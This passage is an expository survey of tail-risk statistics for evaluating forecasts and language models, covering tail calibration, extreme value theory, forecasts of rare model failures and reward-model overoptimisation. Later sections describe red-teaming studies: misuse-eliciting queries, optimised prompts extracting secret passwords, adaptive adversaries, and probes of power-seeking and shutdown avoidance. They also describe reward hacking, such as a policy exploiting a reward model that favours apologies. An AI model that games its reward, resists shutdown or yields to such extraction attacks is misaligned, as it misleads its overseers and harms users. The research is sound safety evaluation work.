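Some properties that are not elicitable alone can be calculated from others that are. For example, an evaluator cannot elicit the variance directly, but can calculate it from the mean and the mean square, which are both elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that the tail index cannot be calculated from any finite list of elicitable properties, provided that those properties change continuously as one distribution is mixed into another and meet some other mild conditions.

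Using many scores does not solve the problem either. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) consider an evaluator who applies a collection of proper scores and takes the largest gap on any of them. Suppose the collection reliably separates a true distribution from every forecast with a heavier tail. Then the largest gap must be infinite when that distribution is the forecast and the truth has a heavier tail. The evaluator would get only a yes-or-no verdict on the tail and could not rank two imperfect forecasts.

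### Quantiles, expected shortfall and fixed thresholds

Many of the quantities that safety decisions depend on are still elicitable despite the theorem. Under ordinary conditions, any quantile is elicitable, including a very high one. The probability of exceeding a fixed threshold is also elicitable, and an evaluator can score it like the probability of any other yes-or-no event.

Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases. It is not elicitable alone, but it is elicitable jointly with the quantile at which those worst cases begin. If outcomes exceed the level q with probability α, then

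expected shortfall = q + E[(Y − q)₊] / α

Once q is known, the remaining quantity is a mean, and means are elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb note that the tail index is often just a tool for extrapolating to quantities like these.

A quantity can be elicitable and still be hard to test. In the example, the model's once-in-1,000 level and the corresponding shortfall are correct to three digits. At one in a billion, the model understates the level threefold and the shortfall almost sixfold. Under a proper score for the one-in-a-billion level, the true value of 61.2 would score better in expectation than the model's 20.7, but an evaluator would need about 130 million cases to expect one outcome between the two.

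### Scoring only the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, get around the theorem by scoring models on ratios of the largest observations. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest. If the top three observations are 200, 75 and 60 and the fourth is 50, the ratios are 4, 1.5 and 1.2. When the tail follows a power law and the threshold is high enough, the ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which a ratio exceeds r with probability r^(−1/ξ). The evaluator replaces each candidate model with the Pareto distribution that its tail index implies, and scores that distribution against the ratios.

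The small share λ no longer hides the difference, because far enough out it multiplies both the probability of exceeding the threshold and the probability of exceeding r times the threshold, so it cancels from their ratio. Two models with different tail indices then differ by the full distance between two Pareto distributions. With the log score, the best-scoring index is the average logarithm of the ratios, known as the Hill estimator. For the three ratios above, it is 0.66. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that the average score converges to its expected value as the sample grows, if k also grows but becomes a vanishing fraction of the sample, so the correct index scores best in the limit.

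Convergence can be slow. In simulations with a true index of 1, the researchers compared candidates of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the true index did not reliably get the best log score. With 100,000, it almost always did for one family of distributions, but for another only when k was a small fraction of the sample.

They also ranked five candidates on 1,340 American claims for injuries in car accidents. Indices of 0.8 and 1 nearly tied for first. In a Pareto distribution, an index of 0.8 means that the average claim above a threshold is five times the threshold, and an index of 1 means that the average is infinite. The data did not show which was closer to the truth. An index of 0.5 scored best among claimants without a lawyer, so the pooled ranking did not hold for all claimants.

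The method can therefore test the tail index in principle, provided the tail follows a power law and the observations are independent and come from one distribution, but it still needs data from the tail. In the one-in-a-million example, the heavy-tailed share supplies most exceedances only above about 18.5, and collecting 100 observations above that level would take around 5 billion cases. Evaluators who score the Pareto limits also ignore the probability a model assigns to exceedances, so a model that sets all these probabilities ten times too low gets the same score as a correct one.

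### Checking occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues propose checking whether forecasts of extremes are reliable, instead of searching for a score that identifies the tail. For a high threshold t, their occurrence ratio compares the number of exceedances with the number that the forecasts imply:

(number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

A ratio above 1 means the forecasts underestimate how often exceedances occur. In the earlier storm example, the forecast is 0.2% a day and the real chance is 2%. Over 5,000 days the forecasts add up to 10 storms, but about 100 occur, so the ratio is about 10.

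The severity check uses only the cases where an exceedance occurred. It locates each outcome within the part of the forecast distribution above t:

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the excess PIT, a version of the probability integral transform for the tail. If the severity forecasts are right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the excesses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 metres per second, but a model predicts an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. About 32% of storms will then land in the top tenth of the predicted severities.

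Comparing the forecast and observed probabilities directly would be less informative. If the forecast and true distributions both have power-law tails, the probability that an exceedance stays within a fixed distance of the threshold tends to zero under each as the threshold rises. The difference between the two probabilities therefore also tends to zero, even if the tails are very different. The excess PIT avoids this problem by measuring each outcome on the forecast's own scale.

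The combined ratio puts the two checks together:

R(u) = (number of exceedances with z ≤ u) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

At u = 1, R(u) is the occurrence ratio. A forecaster is tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1, R(u) tends to u as the threshold approaches the largest possible outcome. In practice, evaluators plot R(u) against u for several thresholds and look for departures from the diagonal.

If the forecast is the same for every case, the occurrence ratio is enough to check tail calibration, because if it is correct at all high thresholds, the severities are correct too. In the one-in-a-million example, the ratio for the exponential model is 1.0006 at a level of 10, 5 at a level of 20 and 42,000 at a level of 30. Checking tail calibration therefore detects a fault that barely affects the expected score. But these are the true ratios, and a test with a million cases has only about a 1%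 chance of including any outcome above 20.

When forecasts vary from case to case, both checks are necessary. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who assigns the right mix of high and low risks to the wrong cases. Each outcome follows an exponential distribution with its own rate, and the forecaster independently draws a rate from the same distribution of rates. The average forecast probability is correct at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But the largest outcomes come from the riskiest cases, which the forecaster cannot recognise. Their severities far exceed the forecasts, and the values of z concentrate near 1 as the threshold rises.

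The severity check can be just as misleading when used alone. A forecaster who predicts exceedances at a tenth of their true frequency still passes it if the forecast gets their relative sizes right.

### How ordinary and tail calibration come apart

A flat PIT histogram over all cases does not guarantee tail calibration. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster predicts at random, with equal probability, either an even spread between −1 and 1 or an even spread between 0 and 2. Every outcome falls in the upper half of the low forecast and the lower half of the high forecast, so the combined histogram is flat.

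At a threshold of 0.9, the errors no longer cancel. One outcome in 10 exceeds the threshold, but the average forecast probability is 30%, so the occurrence ratio is one third. The severity check also fails, because when the forecast runs up to 2, an outcome between 0.9 and 1 always falls in the bottom tenth of the predicted exceedances.

A forecast can also be right about the tail and wrong about almost everything else. In another of Allen and colleagues' examples, outcomes follow a GPD with ξ = 0.25 and a scale of 1. The forecast matches this distribution exactly above 5, which 4% of outcomes exceed, but assigns zero probability to values below 1, where 59% of outcomes fall. This forecast is tail calibrated, but an ordinary PIT histogram would immediately show that it is poor.

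Auto-calibration is a stronger condition that does cover the tail. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, among all the cases given the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Auto-calibration guarantees tail calibration within each such set of cases, but evaluators can rarely check it directly because most forecast distributions are issued only once.

Checking tail calibration over all cases together can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that a forecaster flips a coin before each forecast. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster gives extreme outcomes 1.5 times their true probability; otherwise, the forecaster gives them half. The forecaster passes every check on the pooled cases because the two errors average out and the severities are correct, since an exponential tail has the same shape above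 any threshold. When an evaluator separates the forecasts by coin flip, the occurrence ratios are 0.67 for heads and 2 for tails.

Sometimes a forecast fails because it lacks information about individual cases. If cases differ in risk, a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes is tail calibrated overall, but the forecast's tail is too heavy for the low-risk cases. The injury claims with and without lawyers may be a real example of such groups.

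Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups, such as bins of a variable that forecasters could have used, and reporting the largest distance between R(u) and the diagonal for each group. The evaluator has to choose the groups, and using more groups leaves fewer exceedances in each.

### Rainfall and record heat

In their main application, Allen and colleagues compared one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2017 and 2018. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres. The highest was around the 99.5th percentile, so only about 400 observations exceeded it.

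Each raw forecast was an ensemble of 51 simulations from a physics-based model. Two statistical corrections turned each ensemble into a smooth distribution. One used a logistic distribution, which has an exponential-type tail, and the other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a power-law tail. Both corrected forecasts were fairly reliable by the ordinary PIT check, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better.

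The tail checks reversed the CRPS ranking, which had favoured the logistic forecasts. The logistic forecasts had tails that were far too light, and at 10 and 15 millimetres they failed formal tests of both occurrence and severity. The extreme value forecasts stayed close to the diagonal.

Even the better model failed some tests. Its severity forecasts failed clearly at 5 millimetres and marginally at 10, and its occurrence forecasts failed marginally at 15. These failures are probably less certain than they look, because the tests treated cases as independent even though nearby stations often get rain from the same weather system.

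Some current AI models do well on the same checks. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts for 2022 over all land areas, defining a record as a temperature above the local maximum for that month and hour from 1979 to 2017. For forecasts three days ahead, the occurrence ratio for records was about 0.97 for the operational version of FGN and only slightly lower for GenCast. For the leading physics-based ensemble it was 1.48, so records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the ensemble implied. Both AI models also did well on the severity check.

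A statistical correction of that ensemble erred in the other direction, with a ratio of 0.72. If a miss is a record above every ensemble member, the corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, so counting misses alone would not have revealed its false alarms.

The results cover one year and one variable, and they depend on the choice of reference data. Two standard reconstructions of the weather contained 795,818 and 622,799 local records, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI models lost much of their advantage in forecasting extremes when measured against the second reconstruction, but again had an advantage when measured against weather station data.

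### Training and correcting models for tail calibration

Randomness in training can change a model's tail calibration while barely changing its average score. In the study of British winds described earlier, Wessel and colleagues trained each of their two kinds of neural network 100 times on the same data, so the copies of each kind differed only because of that randomness. Within each kind, the copies had nearly equal CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. In one kind, some copies were reasonably reliable for strong winds and others were badly wrong. In the other, all 100 were miscalibrated for strong winds, to different degrees.

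Adding five times the twCRPS to the training loss cut average tail miscalibration by 49% for both kinds and worsened the CRPS by less than 0.2%. It also made the copies more alike. Penalising tail miscalibration directly was less consistent, with an improvement of 57% for one kind and only 2% for the other. The penalties helped most where the original network was worst, and could slightly harm one already well calibrated in the tail.

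Penalising the wrong kind of miscalibration can make tail calibration worse. For one kind of network, penalising overall miscalibration improved overall calibration by 41% but made tail calibration 59% worse. Penalising only the severity check made the excess PIT values more even but severely worsened everything else the researchers measured, because the penalty did not account for how often exceedances happened.

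Developers who cannot retrain a model can correct its forecasts afterwards. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) describes a method called PostTail for a threshold chosen in advance. Using held-out data, PostTail adjusts the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold to match the observed frequency. It then stretches or compresses the forecast above the threshold until the excess PIT values are spread roughly evenly. The relative probabilities below the threshold stay the same.

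In one simulation, two groups of cases had opposite errors that cancelled in the overall PIT histogram, so a standard recalibration method had nothing to correct. It left an average tail error of 6.5 percentage points, while PostTail reduced the error to 3.6. On eight standard datasets, with the threshold at the 90th percentile, PostTail cut the average tail error from 17.4 to 13.6 points for networks trained on the CRPS. Combining PostTail with twCRPS training gave an error of 12.9 points. For networks already trained with a direct penalty on tail miscalibration, PostTail improved tail calibration further but worsened both the CRPS and the twCRPS. Because PostTail applies one severity correction to all cases, it cannot separate groups whose severity errors cancel.

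The number of exceedances limits both the checks and the corrections. Shahroudi and Kull use a standard inequality which implies that, with m independent exceedances, the observed distribution of excess PIT values lies within

√(ln 40 / (2m))

of the true one with 95% confidence. That is about 14 percentage points for 100 exceedances and 1.4 points for 10,000. The occurrence ratio is uncertain by about 20% with 100 exceedances. If a harm occurs once in a million cases, collecting that many takes about 100 million cases. In simulations with very few exceedances, correcting the tail often made calibration worse, unless the researchers weakened the correction to reflect the shortage of data. With no exceedances at all, PostTail leaves the forecast unchanged.

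## Extrapolating beyond the data with extreme value theory

To estimate the probability of harms worse than any in the test, an evaluator has to assume something about how the tail continues. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima and rare extremes, justifies assuming that the tails of most distributions have nearly the same form above a high enough threshold. An evaluator can then fit that form to the worst test cases and extrapolate beyond the most severe one.

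### Why excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution

If excesses over a threshold follow a GPD with tail index ξ and scale σ, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ is zero. Raising the threshold does not change this form. Among excesses already larger than v, the share larger than v + y is

[(1 + ξ(v + y)/σ) / (1 + ξv/σ)]^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξy/(σ + ξv))^(−1/ξ)

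which is a GPD with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξv. No other continuous family has this property. Now suppose that as the threshold rises, the excesses of some distribution settle into a fixed shape, apart from their scale. That shape must stay the same when the threshold rises further, so it must be a GPD.

This method requires the excesses over a threshold to settle into a limiting shape as the threshold rises. They do for normal, lognormal, exponential, uniform and power-law distributions. They don't for Poisson counts, because the jumps between whole numbers never smooth out, or for a tail that shrinks as slowly as 1/ln x, which is heavier than any power law.

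The theorem does not specify how high the threshold has to be. Suppose an evaluator with unlimited data takes everything above the 95th percentile of a normal distribution and fits a GPD by matching the mean and variance of the excesses. The fitted ξ is −0.13, although the limit for a normal distribution is 0. The fit puts the one-in-a-million level at 4.37 standard deviations, but the true level is 4.75, and about one case in 160,000 exceeds 4.37.

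### Estimating the tail index

Suppose that 5% of cases exceed the threshold and that σ is 1. The level that a share p of all cases exceeds is then

(1/ξ) · [(0.05/p)^ξ − 1]

above the threshold, or ln(0.05/p) when ξ is zero.

| Tail index ξ | Level that 1 excess in 10 passes | Level that 1 excess in 100 passes | Level that 1 case in a million passes | Level that 1 case in a billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
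| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 17.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 48.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 168 |

The rows are close together within the range that a modest test covers. At one case in a million, the level for ξ = 0.2 is 38.5, which is 3.6 times the level for ξ = 0. If the tail is exponential, the probability of passing 38.5 is about one in 10¹⁸.

A test with 2,000 cases would give about 100 excesses. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from n excesses has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) derives a sample-size rule from this classical result. For 100 excesses and ξ near zero, the standard error is about 0.1. An estimate of 0 therefore has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and the one-in-a-million level could be anywhere from 4.4 to 38.5 above the threshold, even if the evaluator knows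 σ. When the true ξ is 0.2, a hypothesis test on 100 excesses rejects ξ = 0 only about half the time.

Several diagnostics help an evaluator judge whether a GPD fits and where to put the threshold. The mean-excess plot shows, for each level v, the average amount by which the observations above v exceed it. For a GPD with ξ below 1, this average is

(σ + ξv) / (1 − ξ)

so the plot is a straight line, flat for an exponential tail, rising for a power law and falling for a bounded one. In the example, it stays at 1 if ξ is zero, and rises from 1.25 at the threshold to 2 at v = 3 if ξ is 0.2. But of 100 excesses, only about 5 in the first case and 10 in the second are larger than 3, so the part of the plot that separates the two is also the noisiest.

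The Hill estimator described earlier assumes a power law and always gives a positive number, so it can make a light tail look heavy. For an exponential distribution, whose true index is 0, it averages about 0.26 when applied to values above the 95th percentile and about 0.13 above the 99.9th. If the evaluator has good reason to expect a power law, however, the Hill estimator is more precise than a GPD fit.

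A threshold-stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at a series of thresholds. Since the ξ of a GPD stays the same as the threshold rises, the estimates should level off once the threshold is high enough. They also become noisier at higher thresholds, because fewer excesses remain. Neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so a short flat stretch can easily occur by chance.

Goodness-of-fit tests, such as the Anderson–Darling test, measure the distance between the observed excesses and the fitted GPD. A rejection is a clear reason not to extrapolate. A pass with few excesses is weak evidence for the fitted tail because many different tails would also pass, and any pass applies only to the range of the data.

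### Whether tail shape distinguishes language models

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) argued that common rankings overrate risky models. They compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic metrics into one score per response. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, the average share of comparisons a model wins against the others. It ranked close to last by second-order stochastic dominance, which compares the average score of each model's worst responses (the CVaR) at every cut-off. It also ranked close to last when ChatGPT scored the responses.

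This result is weaker evidence against averages than it may seem. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, whereas a mean score would count Flan-T5's worst failures in full. First-order dominance, which compares whole distributions without giving the tail extra weight, also put Flan-T5 near the bottom. On a toxicity test with five models, the two kinds of dominance gave the same ranking with few exceptions.

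These rankings depend on how bad the observed tail is. Zhou asked whether the tail's shape, ξ, adds any information about models that already match on the mean and on the average of the worst tenth of scores. In the study, four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The Detoxify classifier then estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

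Before the full runs, Zhou fixed a protocol for comparing two models. The models must have practically equal means and practically equal averages over their worst tenths. Each model needs at least 500 excesses, a GPD fit that passes the Anderson–Darling test, and an estimate of ξ that changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points. A difference in ξ then counts if it exceeds 0.10 and the 95% intervals do not overlap.

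A pilot with 2,000 prompts shows why the minimum number of excesses matters. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model after random noise had disturbed its inputs. With 100 excesses in each condition, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. The difference of 0.28 was well within chance, since the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

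The number of excesses each model needs is at least

2 (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

where Δξ is the difference to detect. For a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 excesses per model, or 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile. A difference of 0.2 takes 7,860 prompts and one of 0.05 takes 125,600. If ξ is near 0.9, as it seemed to be here, all of these figures rise 3.6-fold. Zhou's own rule is stricter than the test behind the formula, and in simulations it needed a true difference of about 0.15 to reach an 80% success rate at 1,570 excesses.

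The full runs at first suggested very heavy tails, with estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95th percentile. A ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. For Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores above the 99th percentile were above 0.9, close to the upper limit, and the estimate of ξ at that threshold was −1.01. Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1−s)), which has no upper limit. After this change, the test did not reject the GPD for any of the four models at the 99th percentile, and the estimates of ξ were between −0.18 and 0.

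Changing the scale removes the artefact but also changes what ξ measures. Taking the logarithm of a power-law quantity gives an exponential tail, so a tail is heavy or light only on a particular scale. A light tail in the logit of a toxicity score shows how quickly scores near 1 become rare, but it does not show how the harm itself is distributed.

One more false positive appeared even on the logit scale. The difference between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, 0.139, passed every check except stability at the 97th percentile, but at none of the other four thresholds. It failed the stability check because Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 across a wider range of thresholds. An analyst who reported only the 97th percentile could have published the difference as a finding.

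In the final analysis, none of the six pairs of models showed a difference in tail shape that met the protocol's requirements. This is limited evidence that no such differences exist. Only one pair matched on both averages, and its indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, and 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 excesses above that threshold, fewer than the protocol's minimum. The study shows how easily a tail index can mislead, and it found no case in which the index added information.

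A second way of scoring the same completions failed for a different reason. The score was how improbable a judge model found each completion, and it had no upper limit. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for every model at every threshold tried. The most extreme completions included fragments of code and web-page boilerplate, and there was no reason to expect a single curve to fit such a mixture.

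### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict failures in deployments much larger than the evaluation. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This measures how close each query comes to causing a failure, even when no failure occurs in the test.

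For a query with elicitation probability p, they define the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ increases, once ψ is high enough. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extends it to the score that one query in n should exceed. This score is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

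Suppose the line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and that one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast elicitation probability is 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

A straight line amounts to a GPD for ψ with ξ fixed at zero. Ten scores are too few to estimate ξ usefully, since the standard error would be about 0.3. Fixing ξ makes the forecast less noisy, but it means assuming a value for the feature of the tail that matters most for extrapolation. Jones and colleagues justify the choice by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models and by how well the forecasts work.

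The main experiments tested misuse. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of harmful technical information, and the researchers measured the probability p that each query would elicit a particular harmful response from two Claude models and their base versions. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the evaluation queries, not just the riskiest ones.

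The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability that at least one response shows the behaviour | 1.3 | 2.5 |

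An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10, so a minority of bad misses must account for much of the average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, whose underestimates also tended to be larger.

The Gumbel-tail method's advantage depended on having enough evaluation data. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the log-normal method was slightly more accurate. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 and the log-normal method's by only 0.08. This may be because the ten highest of 100 scores are not far enough into the tail.

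The third row of the table covers deployments of up to 500,000 queries, in which small risks from individual queries can add up to a near-certain failure.

Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, and asked multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average errors were 0.06 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. They rose to 0.19 and 0.28 when no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Angell and colleagues later applied extreme value theory to importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful response, and predicted both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries from the same dataset.

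These are real successes, but they involved only modest extrapolation. The largest deployments were at most a few thousand times the size of the evaluation sets, and small enough to test directly, unlike the billions of queries people send language models every day.

### When the unseen tail does not continue the observed one

The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight and that the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. They made forecasts for eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 prompts at a time. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was between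 5 and 246 times the median forecast, and this ratio showed no consistent trend with model size.

This is a harsh test, because ten of 44 scores is too large a share to represent the tail well. Larger evaluation sets could reverse the direction of the error. For a similar score on Qwen3-0.6B, with deployments ten times the size of the evaluation set, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that several such scores approach an upper limit, so the true curve flattens while the fitted line continues at the same slope.

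They also show that even if the tail is exactly straight, a line fitted through the top ten scores is too steep on average. For a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast is as high as the correct forecast for a deployment 4.6 times that size. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only 34% of the time. If so, that figure is not evidence that real tails are lighter than the line.

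A new failure mechanism can make the forecast much too low. Suppose that a share ε of queries triggers a different kind of failure. The probability that an evaluation set of m queries contains none of them, while a deployment of n contains at least one, is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If ε is one in 100,000, m is 1,000 and n is a million, this comes to 99%. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary queries. A GPD can fit a curved tail better than a straight line, but fitting one adds no information about the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with their password test, in which a few rare prompts were much better than the rest at extracting the secret. In the version with the strictest instructions to the model, forecasts of the highest leak probability were wrong by four to six orders of magnitude on average.

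An algorithm found the rare prompts in that test by searching for text to which the model was vulnerable, so the prompts also show what an adaptive adversary can do. In the original version, prompts from the mildest family never had a leak probability above 0.7%, while the optimised prompts exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. Jones and colleagues assume that adversaries do not adapt, so that n queries are n random draws. An adversary who revises each attempt based on the last can find in a few hundred queries what random sampling might not produce in billions, so the forecast for n queries no longer applies to them.

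Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change its probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude, even when the rewording had no hostile intent. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) therefore define a tail probability only relative to a stated distribution of prompts. They generated artificial prompts from the vocabularies of several language models and estimated how often other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long outputs. For ten open-weight models, they also estimated how often outputs were extremely repetitive. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and the researchers warn against reading any of them as a rate in deployment.

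Inputs may change less from one model release to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in those responses with the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction, for "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2.

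That miss came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for forecasts based on recent traffic, but it concerns behaviours common enough to be counted. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about one case in 33,000. An evaluator would still need to extrapolate to estimate the rate of anything rarer.

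If the evaluator can show that coverage is at most K, they can correct for the shift in inputs by forecasting for K × n queries instead of n. In the worked example, with K = 10 and 100,000 deployment queries, the forecast rises from 1.7% to 6.5%. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a version of this correction. It does not fix errors in the line, and an adaptive adversary can make K so large that the corrected forecast is useless.

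Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model instead of changing the forecasting method. In the original password test, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The minimal-change version cut the error on the toxic user prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the training sets have to be as large as a simulated deployment, and the method was tested only on kinds of prompt that were also in the training data.

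An evaluator can check an extrapolation by fitting it to a small random part of the evaluation set and using it to forecast the worst case in the rest. An accurate forecast supports the extrapolation only for failures common enough to be likely to appear in the full set. By the rule of three, the set needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including a failure that affects one query in 100,000.

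## Reward models and the errors that optimisation seeks out

Adversaries search for a model's errors, and developers do the same unintentionally whenever they train against a reward model or use one to select outputs.

Developers fit a reward model to pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry form given earlier, the log score that training minimises is, for each pair,

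log(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The score is 0.313 nats when d is 1, 0.0067 when d is 5 and 0.00005 when d is 10. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, doubling the margin hardly changes the loss, so the data do little to stop the model from exaggerating a high reward. Held-out accuracy, the share of pairs for which d is positive, ignores the margin altogether.

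Developers use the fitted model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model itself to produce outputs with high rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The KL penalty, with weight β, discourages large departures from π₀.

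Any reward is an output's true quality plus the reward model's error. An output can therefore get a high reward by being good or by being overrated, and optimisation favours both. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A language model trained against it can raise its reward by apologising more.

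The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard way to study it. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the data used to train smaller proxy models, so researchers can measure both rewards during optimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the problem persisted throughout those experiments, although larger proxies and more data reduced it.

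### Two reward models with the same average error

Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and two reward models each add an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1, so both have a mean squared error of 1. The first model's error is normal. The second's follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. The second model ranks more pairs of random outputs correctly (79% compared with 75%) because most of its errors are smaller.

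The table shows the average true quality of the output with the highest reward.

| Outputs drawn (N) | True quality with normal error | True quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With normal error, quality and error contribute equally to a high reward. The highest of a million rewards averages 6.88, and half of that is quality. With heavy-tailed error, the highest reward averages about 81, and almost all of it is error, because about one output in a million has an error above 60, while fewer than one in a million have a quality above 5. An output with a large reward u then has an expected quality of only about 4/u.

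A developer who compared the two models on held-out pairs would choose the second. That choice would be right for picking the best of ten outputs but very bad for picking the best of a million.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

As mentioned earlier, heavy-tailed error can defeat a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL cost is roughly

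(c/t) · ln(c / (t · p))

where p is the original probability of exceeding t. A heavy tail means that ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

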